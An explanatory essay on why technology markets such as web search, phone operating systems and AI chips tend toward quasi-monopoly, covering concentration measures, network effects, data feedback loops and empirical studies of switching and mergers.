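# Why technology platforms tend toward quasi-monopoly, and whether antitrust or a strong state can restrain them

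## What is a quasi-monopoly, and where does one exist in technology?

A quasi-monopoly is a market where one firm, or a very small group, holds most of the business and the remaining rivals do not effectively constrain it. Web search is the clearest example in technology. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide. Bing is second with about 5%, even though its owner, Microsoft, has plenty of money to invest in it. Phone operating systems similarly have two main suppliers. Such products are often platforms, which are services that connect groups of users (buyers and sellers, or app makers and phone owners) and set the terms on which they meet.

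Economists disagree about why so many technology markets become quasi-monopolies. The usual explanations are that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, that the leading firm's larger store of data keeps its product better, and that capital concentrates in the firms already ahead. People disagree at least as much about the remedy. Courts can punish or split a dominant firm, legislators can write rules for it in advance, and a powerful state can overrule it, but any institution strong enough to restrain the largest companies may itself need limits on its power.

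### Share and power

Economists worry about market power, not Google's 90% share in itself. Market power is the ability to keep price above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A seller who charges $10 for something that costs $6 to supply earns $4 a sale, and would profit from raising the price to $11 if fewer than one customer in five left. A firm with 90% of sales has very little market power if all its customers would leave after such a price rise, while a firm with 30% may have plenty if its customers have nowhere else to go. Some papers blur the distinction between market share and market power. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), for example, defines market power as control of a whole market by one firm or a handful, which is closer to what economists usually call concentration.

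Google has long answered concerns about its market power by saying that competition is a click away. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google. The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and walked them through the setting, but only 1.2% of the Google users moved to Bing. They offered most of another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. Afterward, a third of those who had switched chose to stay, most of them saying Bing was better than they had expected.

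So most people prefer Google, but many of them have not tried anything else. This lack of experience with alternatives is a barrier to entry, a lasting obstacle that keeps new rivals from entering or growing, even though users are free to switch. In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to their results, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raises Bing's share from 11% to 24% and leaves Google with about three quarters of the market. The estimate covers only US desktop search. Changing a default may be harder on a phone, and people who take paid online surveys may not be typical.

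How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. A firm that invents a product starts with the whole market. This is not a concern at first, because the early profits reward the invention and attract imitators who compete them away. The lead becomes a problem when imitators have had years to catch up and have not. According to MPGOne's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which compiles data from the web-analytics firm StatCounter, Google's yearly average share of the search market stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% throughout that period, despite the spread of smartphones and the arrival of ChatGPT. Such a long lead is hard to dismiss as a passing phase, though it does not prove that a barrier exists, since a firm can also stay ahead by staying better.

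### Measuring concentration

Competition agencies boil market shares down to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. A market with shares of 90, 5 and 5 scores

90² + 5² + 5² = 8,100 + 25 + 25 = 8,150.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from close to zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for one firm with the entire market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index captures differences that the combined share of the top three firms would miss. The top three hold 90% of both a market split 30-30-30-10 and one split 70-10-10-10, but the first market scores 2,800 and the second 5,200.

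US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. Five equal firms would score 2,000, just above the threshold, and six would score 1,667, just below it. The agencies set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) recounts, returned it to 1,800 in the 2023 merger guidelines. Those guidelines still shape merger review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Search is far above either threshold, since even the friction-free market that Allcott and colleagues model, split 76 to 24, would score about 6,350.

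Agencies use the index mainly to screen mergers. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which is 2ab. If the merged market scores above 1,800 and the rise exceeds 100 points, the agencies presume the merger is harmful, though the firms can rebut this. In the 90-5-5 market, the leader would add 900 points by buying one of its rivals. Buying a promising start-up with half a percent of the market would add only 90 points, so the presumption would not apply, although that purchase may matter most for future competition. The agencies can still challenge such a deal on other grounds.

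Market share also depends on how the market is defined. Search Engine Journal gives Google 84.13% of search in the United States and roughly 82% on desktop worldwide. None of these counts includes chatbots, which now answer questions that people used to type into a search box. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026) lists 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and a Google share of 91.05% that October, so Google can keep its share of traditional search while some searching moves elsewhere. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, would replace the single number with a dashboard that also covers entry, innovation, ease of switching and access to key inputs, with weights that vary by technology and over time. This seems sensible, though the choice of weights would largely determine the conclusion.

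### Why one supplier can be the cheapest

Some markets concentrate because one firm can serve all the customers at a lower cost than several firms could. Suppose 20 million people want a program that costs $100 million to write and $1 per customer to deliver and support. The $100 million is a fixed cost, which a firm pays however much it sells, and the $1 is a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. One firm can serve everyone for $120 million, or $6 per customer. If two firms each write their own program and serve 10 million customers, each spends $110 million, or $11 per customer.

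Average cost falling as output grows is what economists mean by economies of scale. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could. Writing C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for any way of dividing the market's total output between two firms. In the example C(Q) is $100 million plus $1 times Q, and the right-hand side is larger by exactly $100 million however the firms divide the customers, because the second firm has to write the program all over again.

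Economies of scale lead to a natural monopoly if average cost keeps falling until output meets total demand, since any smaller firm would then have a higher cost per unit than one large firm. But economies of scale often run out before that point. If a factory is most efficient at making 10 million units and total demand is 20 million, two factories cost no more than one giant one, and probably less.

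Goldstein and Salib give the example of a ping-pong ball factory big enough to supply the world. A second factory would be wasteful. It would also be a bad investment, because competition would push the price down to marginal cost and neither owner would recover the cost of building. In the software example, two firms that compete until the price falls to $1 lose $100 million each, so a potential rival who foresees this stays out.

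Firms do not always compete that hard on price, however. Suppose the price stays at $15 and the firms share the customers equally. Two firms then make $40 million each, but if a third entered, each would lose about $7 million. With the same costs, the market can therefore support one firm or two, depending on how fiercely the entrant expects firms to compete on price. Many technology markets have settled at roughly one or two firms.

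Software resembles a natural monopoly because copying it costs almost nothing, so its average cost keeps falling at volumes where a factory's would have levelled off. But a second program can do things the first cannot, and some customers will pay for the difference, whereas a second railway along the same route only duplicates the first. The cost of entry also depends on the leader's spending as well as on engineering. The more a leading search company chooses to spend on improving its results, the more a challenger has to spend to match it. Services that run in data centres, such as search and AI models, also have a significant cost for every query.

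### Where the shares stand

Most of the available figures come from commercial trackers, which measure different things. For phones, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* covers handsets sold, while MobiLoud relays StatCounter's data on web traffic. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of business spending on cloud computing, which is computing power and storage rented over the internet. Estimates for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, differ too widely to rely on any one of them. They come from Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) and Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), which relays an analysis by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

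| Market (worldwide) | Shares | What the share counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Google 90.4%, Bing 4.9% | Use of search engines | Jan–Sept 2026 | MPGOne |
| Phone operating systems | Android 74%, iOS 21%, HarmonyOS 5% | Phones sold | Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Phone operating systems | Android 68.5%, iOS 31.3% | Mobile web traffic | Jan–Sept 2026 | MobiLoud |
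| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Business spending | Q3 2026 | Haranas |
| AI chips | Nvidia about 90% | AI accelerator market | Aug 2026 | Huxiu |
| AI chips | Nvidia 83% | Chip revenue | 2023–2025 | Eastmoney |
| AI chips | Nvidia about 60% | Computing power supplied | Nov 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| AI chips | Nvidia 39% | Future computing that leading AI labs have contracted for | Nov 2026 | Eastmoney |

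Search and phone operating systems are quasi-monopolies by any of these measures. Google leads in both, with Android as its phone operating system. The phone operating system market scores about 5,900 on the concentration index by sales. Shares vary by country. Apple's iOS had 54% of sales in the US, and Huawei's HarmonyOS had 22% in mainland China.

Cloud computing is not a quasi-monopoly. Its concentration index is roughly 1,350, below the American threshold. Amazon has led the market for well over a decade, but its share fell from 29% to 26% in the past year while Google's rose from 13% to 16%. The three leaders' combined share has been steadier than their individual shares. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2025. Their latest shares again add up to 61%, and the market has more than doubled since 2023.

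Nvidia is harder to classify. Estimates of its market share vary partly because two of its customers, Google and Amazon, also design chips, largely for their own data centres. These chips make up a smaller share of revenue than of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, values Google's chips at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, but Nvidia's at the full selling price, so Nvidia's high markup inflates its share of revenue. The Eastmoney headline exaggerates Nvidia's decline by comparing the 39% figure, a forecast for a few very large buyers, with its 83% share of all revenue. Nvidia still has a clear majority of computing power, and that share alone adds about 3,600 points to the index.

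MySpace was the dominant social network of the mid-2000s but collapsed soon after Facebook entered the market. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that a large user base does not protect a platform when rivals are cheap to start and easy to switch to. Facebook's owner, Meta, has lasted far longer, although a US judge ruled in November 2025 that the government had failed to prove it holds a monopoly.

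Competitors elsewhere had not eroded Nvidia's lead, but in China it has shrunk within a couple of years, mainly because of government policy rather than better or cheaper rival chips. Nvidia held 55% of the country's AI accelerator market in 2025, against nearly 41% for Chinese makers, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), from the investment firm AdValorem, cites later figures from the same research company that put Nvidia at 34% and Huawei at 28% for the first half of 2026. American export controls cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's most advanced products, and Beijing pressed agencies and companies to buy domestic ones, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reported.

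### The harms at issue

The textbook harm from a quasi-monopoly is higher prices. Huxiu puts the price of a top Nvidia chip at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. The gap between Nvidia and rivals with similar costs is better evidence of overcharging than the margin alone, because chip designers, like software firms, must charge well above marginal cost to recover their large fixed costs. Search users pay nothing, so any overcharge there falls on advertisers. A dominant firm can also underpay its suppliers and workers.

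When a product is free, the damage is more likely to show up as worse quality. Google's internal experiments suggested that it could make its search results significantly worse and lose little revenue. A US court cited these experiments when it ruled in 2024 that Google is a monopolist. Allcott and colleagues found something similar when they paid people to use Bing and reversed the order of its results for some of them. These users noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The sample was too small to distinguish that fall from chance, and the true effect could be as large as 9 points. If users hardly react to quality, competition gives a firm little reason to provide it.

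A quasi-monopoly could either slow innovation or encourage it. A firm without serious rivals has less reason to replace a product that already sells. But firms fund much invention because they hope to gain market power, which is why governments grant patents. Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power in AI could mean lower prices and better products in the long run, drawing on work for which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. Their argument is persuasive for a firm that expects challengers, but much less so for one whose position no longer depends on what it invents.

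Political influence is a different sort of harm, and the hardest to measure. A US House subcommittee warned in 2020 that search engines can "pick winners and losers" across the economy, since a business that people cannot find has few customers. Search engines can do the same to news and political argument. Large firms can also lobby, fund campaigns and threaten to invest elsewhere. None of this requires market power in the economist's sense. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has only about 25% of its market but took in $46 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Nor does market power always bring political influence, since the only pharmacy in a small town has market power but no political weight. The Congressional Research Service notes that some US courts read merger law as concerned mainly with economic welfare. A remedy that lowers prices may therefore leave a firm's political influence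 unchanged.

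## When do network effects leave a market with one winner?

Network effects make a product more useful to each person as more people use it, whereas economies of scale lower a large firm's costs. If the network effect is strong enough, the market tips, meaning that one firm's lead in users becomes large enough to draw in everyone else. But many markets with network effects never tip. Young Americans, for example, use TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube side by side. Whether one firm wins depends largely on which product people expect others to choose and whether they have to pick only one.

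### Direct and indirect effects

A messaging app has a direct network effect, since every friend who joins gives you one more person to write to. A phone's network effect is mostly indirect. A large number of owners attracts developers, whose apps benefit everyone with that phone. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes both effects and adds a third, from after-sales service. Foreign carmakers, for example, sold fewer cars at first because buyers knew that the companies' service networks were thin.

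On a marketplace the indirect effect runs both ways, because buyers come for the sellers and sellers for the buyers. A new marketplace therefore has a chicken-and-egg problem. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, analysed how platforms use prices to attract both groups. Suppose the value of a transaction ranges evenly from $0 to $10 among buyers and from $0 to $4 among sellers, and each transaction costs the platform $2. If the platform charges buyers b and sellers s, its profit is proportional to

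(b + s − 2) × (10 − b) × (4 − s).

The platform's profit is highest when buyers pay $6 and sellers pay nothing. A platform may therefore let one group in free even when it has no competitors, so a price of zero does not show that it lacks market power. Makers of game consoles sell the console cheaply and collect royalties from game developers, while makers of PC operating systems charge users and help developers.

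Web search does not fit these patterns well. One person's use of a search engine does not directly benefit other users, and although advertisers go where the users are, few people choose a search engine for its advertisements. Network effects therefore explain little of Google's 90% share unless data from its users improve the results.

### Why a better product can fail

Suppose 100 people use a messaging network and each gains 0.5 for every other person on it, or 49.5 in all. An entrant offers a product that is better by 20, thanks to features that people would enjoy even alone. Each person can use only one network. Someone who expects m of the other 99 people to be on the new network should switch if

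20 + 0.5m > 0.5(99 − m),

which requires m to be at least 30. Counting the person who is deciding, the new network needs more than 30 people.

| Others expected on the new network | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 39.5 | 30 |
| 30 | 34.5 | 35 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 45 |
| 99 | 0 | 69.5 |

Each person would be better off by 20 if everyone moved, but would lose 29.5 by moving alone. It therefore makes sense for each person to stay as long as the others do, and the better product can fail without anyone making a mistake. Switching costs (the money, time or stored material a user loses by changing provider) make this more likely. If switching cost each user 10, at least 40 others would have to move before it made sense to join them, instead of 30.

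Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, studied the same problem for a phone company launching a new service such as video calling. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, explains the model in modern terms. Suppose that, if everyone subscribed, people would pay amounts ranging evenly from $0 to $100, and that they will pay only a fraction f of this when a fraction f of the population subscribes. At a price of p dollars, the share of people who want the service is then

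1 − p/(100f).

At $16, the service can hold steady with either 20% or 80% of the population subscribed. The critical mass is 20%. Below that, people drop out, which makes the service less useful to the rest, until nobody is left. Above it, the service grows until it reaches 80%. At any price above $25, the service cannot keep any subscribers, although three quarters of the population would pay more than $25 if everyone else subscribed.

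Rohlfs suggested temporarily giving the service free to a carefully chosen group, or starting with a low price and raising it. An entrant in the 100-user example could pay people to move one at a time. The first would need 29.5, the second 28.5, and so on. After the entrant had paid 30 people a total of 450, the rest would follow without payment, and the move would be worth 2,000 to users as a whole. A real entrant, however, does not know these numbers. Rohlfs warned that the promotion could be ruinous and that there was no guarantee the service could survive.

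### How expectations and accidents pick the winner

In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers first form expectations about the size of each network. Firms then decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations are correct. Suppose the most eager customers would pay $10 for a product that nobody else used, and this amount falls by $1 with each further thousand customers. An expected network of y thousand people adds 4√y dollars to what each customer would pay, and production costs nothing.

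If customers expect two equal firms, each sells to about 6,800 people at $6.80. If they expect one firm to dominate, it sells to about 11,900 people at $11.90, and its rival could not attract anyone even at a price of zero. Products, costs and tastes are the same in both cases, and only customers' expectations differ. A firm with a strong reputation may therefore win partly because customers expect it to win.

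Chance can also decide which technology wins. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people arriving in random order to choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. If people value their preferred technology by an extra 10 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value, then once A is more than ten users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never recovers.

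Until one side wins, which takes 121 new users on average, technology A's lead goes up and down at random. Each technology starts with an even chance, but if A gets five users ahead, its chance rises to about 73%. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) compared this to drivers on an island who have yet to settle on a side of the road. A dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side everyone uses. The winner need not be the better technology, and a small tax or subsidy will not dislodge it afterward.

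In Arthur's model, users choose a technology permanently, so lock-in happens easily. Schmalensee objects that much of the theory after Rohlfs dealt with such lasting choices, like buying a video recorder, whereas people can leave an online service at any time or use several. His objection is a good one for social networks.

### What keeps a market from tipping

Using several competing services at once, called multi-homing, removes the threshold from the 100-user example. A person who keeps the old account can still reach everyone there, so the new product is worth adding whenever the trouble of running two apps is less than 20, even if nobody else joins.

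The movement of academics from Twitter, now X, to the similar network Bluesky fits this well. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker et al., 2025) traced 276,431 academics and found that 18% had opened a Bluesky account by December 2024. Friends often join together simply because they are alike or have read the same news. To isolate the influence of friends, the paper used a Brazilian court's suspension of X in August 2024, comparing academics outside Brazil who had many, few or no Brazilian contacts, and also compared similar users day by day. A contact's move roughly doubled a person's chance of joining within a day, and the effect faded within a week.

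One contact on Bluesky was usually enough for an academic to join. Few waited for a large share of their contacts to move, as people in the 100-user example have to. By early 2025, fewer than one in five of the academics who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, and those who had joined were more active on X than those who had not. Multi-homing helps an entrant get started, but it also lets the old network keep its users. Academics may move more easily than most people because they use their real names online and are easy to find again.

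Multi-homing also matters in two-sided markets. If most American Express customers also carry a Visa card, a shop can refuse American Express without losing many sales. Visa can then win shops over by cutting its fee, as Rochet and Tirole explain. Most people carry only one phone, but developers can write their apps for both Android and iOS. This helps both systems survive, though it has not left much room for others. Schmalensee thought in 2011 that smartphones were unlikely to be a winner-take-all market, since people replaced them often and could switch cheaply. He was right that no single firm would win, but two of Apple and Google's competitors at the time, Microsoft and BlackBerry's maker, RIM, have since given up their phone systems.

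Differing tastes can split a market even when nobody uses two networks. Suppose the entrant's features are worth 50 to each of 40 people and nothing to the other 60, so the average is still 20. The 40 will leave even if each expects to be alone on the new network, because 50 is more than the 49.5 they give up. The other 60 will stay, since each gets 29.5 from the old network and would get only 20 from the new one.

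People also care much more about some users than others. If the 100 people form groups of ten friends, and each person gains 5.5 from each friend on the same network and nothing from anyone else, someone with nine friends on the old network still gets 49.5 from it. But switching now becomes worthwhile once three friends have switched, instead of 30 people, so an entrant can win one group at a time.

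In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) estimated how much such connections are worth. They asked 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much they would need to be paid to give up each network for a month, and asked some of them to rank their contacts by value. On average, a network was worth $78 to $101 a month. Specific connections accounted for between 8.1% of the value on X and 23.7% on Facebook. The remainder may include other network effects, such as having more strangers' posts to read.

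The survey also helps explain why several social networks coexist. Job seekers valued LinkedIn more, and Facebook less, than other people did. Users valued a contact more if they were also connected to that person on another network, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks complement one another. A simpler explanation could be that people tend to connect with their closest friends on several apps.

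Crowding works against tipping more directly. Rohlfs assumed that extra subscribers never make a service worse, but noted an exception for life insurance salesmen who join to pester the others. If each additional user in the 100-user example lowered a product's value to its other users by 0.5 instead of raising it by 0.5, the better product would attract 70 people and the worse one 30. Neither could take the whole market, because as one grew, users would switch to the other.

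Interoperability lets a rival's product work with a platform and reach its users, which removes the leader's advantage. People can email each other, for example, whichever provider they use. If the networks in the 100-user example were interoperable, everyone could reach the other 99 from either product, and the first person to switch would gain 20.

Leading firms therefore have reason to resist compatibility. In the earlier example from Katz and Shapiro's model, two compatible products would each attract about 9,000 customers at $9, more in total than under either a dominant firm or two incompatible products. But before any cost of making the products compatible, the dominant firm's profit would fall from about $142,000 to $81,000, while two equal firms would see their profits rise from $46,000 each to $81,000. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks tend to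 oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while small firms favour it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits. This is one reason some legislators want to require compatibility.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A threatened ban on TikTok in the United States let researchers test whether people's choices depend on what others do. For *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in early January 2025, days before the ban was due. They assigned each person one app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) and asked how much money they would want for giving it up for four weeks. Participants answered for three situations: TikTok stayed available, they alone had to stop using TikTok, or the whole country lost it.

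Participants did not, on balance, value Snapchat more when only they lost TikTok. On balance, they valued it more when everyone lost TikTok than when they lost it alone. The share who valued it more exceeded the share who valued it less by 15.5 percentage points, and the gap was 16 points for YouTube and 25 for Instagram. A follow-up survey suggested that people expected friends to move to Snapchat and video makers to move to YouTube. An experiment that removes one person at a time can therefore understate how much a rival would gain if many users left together. The participants were young volunteers stating what they would accept, and actual behaviour during a long ban might differ.

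Some people use a network that they would prefer did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram. By the usual measure, which takes other people's use as given, the students benefited from both apps. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who stay off an app while others use it, the net benefit was negative. High use is thus weak evidence that people are glad a network exists, since each may join mainly to avoid being left out.

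### The Rover and DogVacay merger

If network effects are strong enough, users should be better off when two competing platforms combine. Farronato, Fong and Fradkin (2022) tested this in *Dog Eat Dog* using Rover and DogVacay, the two largest American websites for finding a dog sitter. Rover bought DogVacay in March 2017, closed it by early July and invited its users to move. Over the previous five years, only 3.3% of customers and 7.6% of sitters had made a booking on both sites.

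In the researchers' model, users differ in how much they like each site. If Rover has a share s of the market, and v(s) is the value of belonging to a network of that size, the merger changes the average user's benefit by

[v(1) − s·v(s) − (1 − s)·v(1 − s)] − s(1 − s).

The part in square brackets is the gain from a larger network, and s(1 − s) is the loss from having only one site to choose from. With an even split, the merger helps users on average only if v(1) − v(0.5) is more than 0.25, and theory alone cannot show whether it is.

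People want a sitter nearby, so each zip code is close to being a separate market. The merger changed little in zip codes where Rover already had more than 80% of the business. The study paired each zip code where Rover had been weaker with one of these that had a similar number of active sitters, then compared what happened after the merger.

Rover's existing customers made 26% more bookings where Rover's share had been below 20%, and about 17% more where it had been between 20% and 60%. More of them looked for a sitter, though those who looked were no more likely to find one. DogVacay's former customers also gained access to a larger network, but their bookings fell by at least 10% relative to those of Rover customers whose network had grown by a similar amount, and their requests succeeded less often.

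Many DogVacay users never moved their accounts to Rover. Customers who had booked the same sitter several times were especially likely to leave, even more so if that sitter did not move. Some probably kept hiring the sitter privately, while other customers and sitters could not find each other on the new site. Completely new customers did no better with one site than with two, so habit does not fully explain why combining the sites brought no overall benefit.

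These losses cancelled out the gains. Total bookings should have risen most where the two sites had split the market evenly, but the increase there was too small to distinguish from zero. Where Rover had held less than 40%, total bookings fell by about 7.5%, though this result was only marginally significant. On average, users were not substantially better off with one combined platform.

Rover did not raise its fees after the merger, so higher prices cannot explain this. But the data end in January 2018, about six months after DogVacay closed, and customers who hired their old sitter privately may have been quite happy. The losses would probably be smaller in ride-hailing, where people rarely want the same driver again. Even that market has not tipped completely, and Farronato suggests in *Debunking the Myth of Network Effects* that Uber and Lyft may still compete because tastes differ.

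### How a leader can collapse

Network effects make a leading network hard to leave, but they can also speed up its fall. In the 100-user example, each departure lowers the value of staying by 0.5 for each remaining user and raises the value of switching by 0.5. Once 40 others have left, staying is worse than switching by 10.5, and once 60 have left, by 30.5. As this gap widens, the leader loses users faster and faster.

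MySpace was ahead of Facebook at first, but its lead did not lock in the market. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, a short account of Arthur's ideas, nonetheless cites Facebook's later victory as a case of a company getting ahead and locking in a market. Aral and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that Facebook won by recruiting groups of college friends, while MySpace's users were loosely connected. A student whose friends had all joined Facebook lost little by leaving MySpace, even though it had millions of other users. Schmalensee notes that this strategy matches Rohlfs's earlier suggestion to build a network out of small, self-sustaining groups.

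Network effects were not the only cause of the collapse, as Schmalensee also says, and nobody can tell from one case how much they hastened it. Facebook may simply have been the better product. It also grew when many people had not yet joined any social network and so had none to leave. A challenger to Facebook today has far fewer such people to recruit, though it can still ask Facebook's users to open a second account.

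## Does having more data keep the leader ahead?

A common explanation for Google's lead in web search is its data. The search engine records which links people click and whether they soon come back to try another. It can then move the most useful link higher for the next person who enters the same words. This creates a data feedback loop, in which better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results again.

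Suppose a search engine gains 100 users, and the data from each new user improve its results enough to attract g more. Those users bring in others in turn, so the total gain is

100 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 100 / (1 − g).

Data from each additional user attract g more users, where g is the resulting improvement in quality multiplied by the number of users that each unit of quality attracts. If g is 0.5, an initial 100 users eventually become 200. If g is 0.01, they become 101. If g is 1 or more, growth continues until the market runs out of users. A data lead therefore entrenches a firm only if more data still improve a product that already has plenty, and if users notice the improvement and choose the product because of it.

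Data keeps the leader ahead only if rivals also lack a substitute for it, such as a better method. Google had such a method when it overtook Yahoo, according to *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025). In the 1990s Yahoo sorted websites by hand, while Google ranked pages by the links between them, a method that required no user data. Google began using click records in 2001 and led the market by 2003.

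### Learning from everyone and learning from one person

Google Maps uses data from all its drivers to predict traffic, so each driver benefits from the others. Google's Nest thermostat adapts to the habits of one household, which gains nothing from the neighbours' thermostats. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call the first across-user learning and the second within-user learning. Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows with use, because a new thermostat has to learn the household's habits from scratch, but it does not create a network effect.

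In their model, a product is worth s + f(N) to each customer, where s is its value without any data, N is the number of past customers, and f(N) rises with N up to a ceiling. Suppose the leader's product has reached its ceiling and is worth $12. An entrant's product, which costs the same to make, is worth $8 at first and gains $2 with each year of serving the market, up to $14. If the leader sells at cost, the entrant must sell $4 below cost in the first year and $2 below in the second. It breaks even in the third year and earns $2 per customer every year after that. A patient investor would accept these early losses. If the entrant's ceiling were only $11, no subsidy would pay off. The leader's current data advantage therefore matters less than how good each product can eventually become.

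Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins regardless of the kind of learning, but earns less when the learning is about individual customers. A customer's choice today affects the offers they will get later. Customers therefore have some reason to keep the losing firm competitive, and the winner must charge less to keep them.

Search differs from this example because users already pay nothing, so an entrant cannot win them with a lower price. It can pay them, as Microsoft does by giving Bing users rewards worth up to $10 a month. Search engines can also combine both kinds of learning. Someone who expects to stay with one search engine while it adapts to them will want to start with the one that other people will keep improving. Hagiu and Wright therefore think that Google probably benefits from a real network effect in search, even though switching costs nothing. But in *Data-enabled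 learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, they judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock users in.

### How much Google's data would improve Bing

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal records to estimate the value of more data. They took 43,991 search terms that did not appear in Bing's records for the previous year and followed them for a year, through about 12 million searches. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicked the top link.

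Comparing common search terms with rare ones would be misleading, because a term like "facebook.com" is both common and easy to answer. The click-through rate for a single term can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. The first people to search for a news story may want to read about it, while later ones only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that accompanied a change in the top link. This method is valid if more data affect clicks only by changing which links appear and in what order.

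The click-through rate turned out to rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches n:

click-through rate ≈ a + b ln(n).

Each doubling of the number of searches raises the click-through rate by about the same amount, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. For Bing as a whole, a doubling would add about 0.6 percentage points. The researchers treat Google as having 4.28 times as much data, or slightly more than two doublings, which would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. The result does not depend much on that ratio. Eight times as much data, which is closer to the gap between the two firms' shares of US desktop search, would raise the rate to about 25.4% by the same formula.

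A small lead in quality can also last, because quality grows with the logarithm of data. If Google always has about four times as much data as Bing, its lead stays about the same even as both firms collect more.

The researchers describe this analysis as more speculative than the rest of their work. It relies on new search terms, few of which become very popular, so the estimates for popular terms are extrapolated. Accounting for what Bing can learn from similar searches raises the predicted gain only from 1.3 to 1.5 points. Microsoft supplied the data. Three of the five authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation. Microsoft had no right to review the paper, according to the authors' summary on ProMarket.

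### Why small search engines gain more

Klein and colleagues found larger benefits from data at Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and ran the same searches with 12 different amounts of data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. Assessors who didn't know which search engine had produced each result then rated Cliqz's top five results for 493 search terms on a seven-point scale, alongside results from Google and Bing.

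For popular terms, the quality of Cliqz's results levelled off once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare terms, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare terms than for popular ones. Each rare term came up about once a week among the users whose searches Cliqz recorded, but together these terms made up 74% of the traffic. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

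The experiment shows that more data would have helped Cliqz, but it doesn't show that data alone could have brought it level with Google, which may also have a better algorithm for rare terms. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen studied a small Chinese search engine that relied partly on data from the market leader. When they removed access to this data for some users, the click-through rate on the company's search suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues. This drop is proportionally similar to the gain predicted for Bing, though it applies to search suggestions rather than search results.

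Schäfer and Sapi, in *Complementarities in learning from data*, used Yahoo search logs from 2010 to test whether knowing more about each user makes everyone's clicks more informative. If a search engine knows that someone follows football, the link that person clicks after searching for an ambiguous name helps it serve other football fans. They found that results for a search term improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching for it. Estimates that ignore this interaction may understate a large firm's advantage.

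These findings conflict less with the Bing estimate than they seem to. In Schäfer and Sapi's data, a search term's click-through rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points as the term goes from 1 search to 5,000. The curve Allcott and colleagues fitted to Bing's data implies a larger rise, of 6.1 points. The studies differ mainly in how much data the search engine starts with. Cliqz had very little for most terms, whereas Bing is already well past the point where each extra search helps most.

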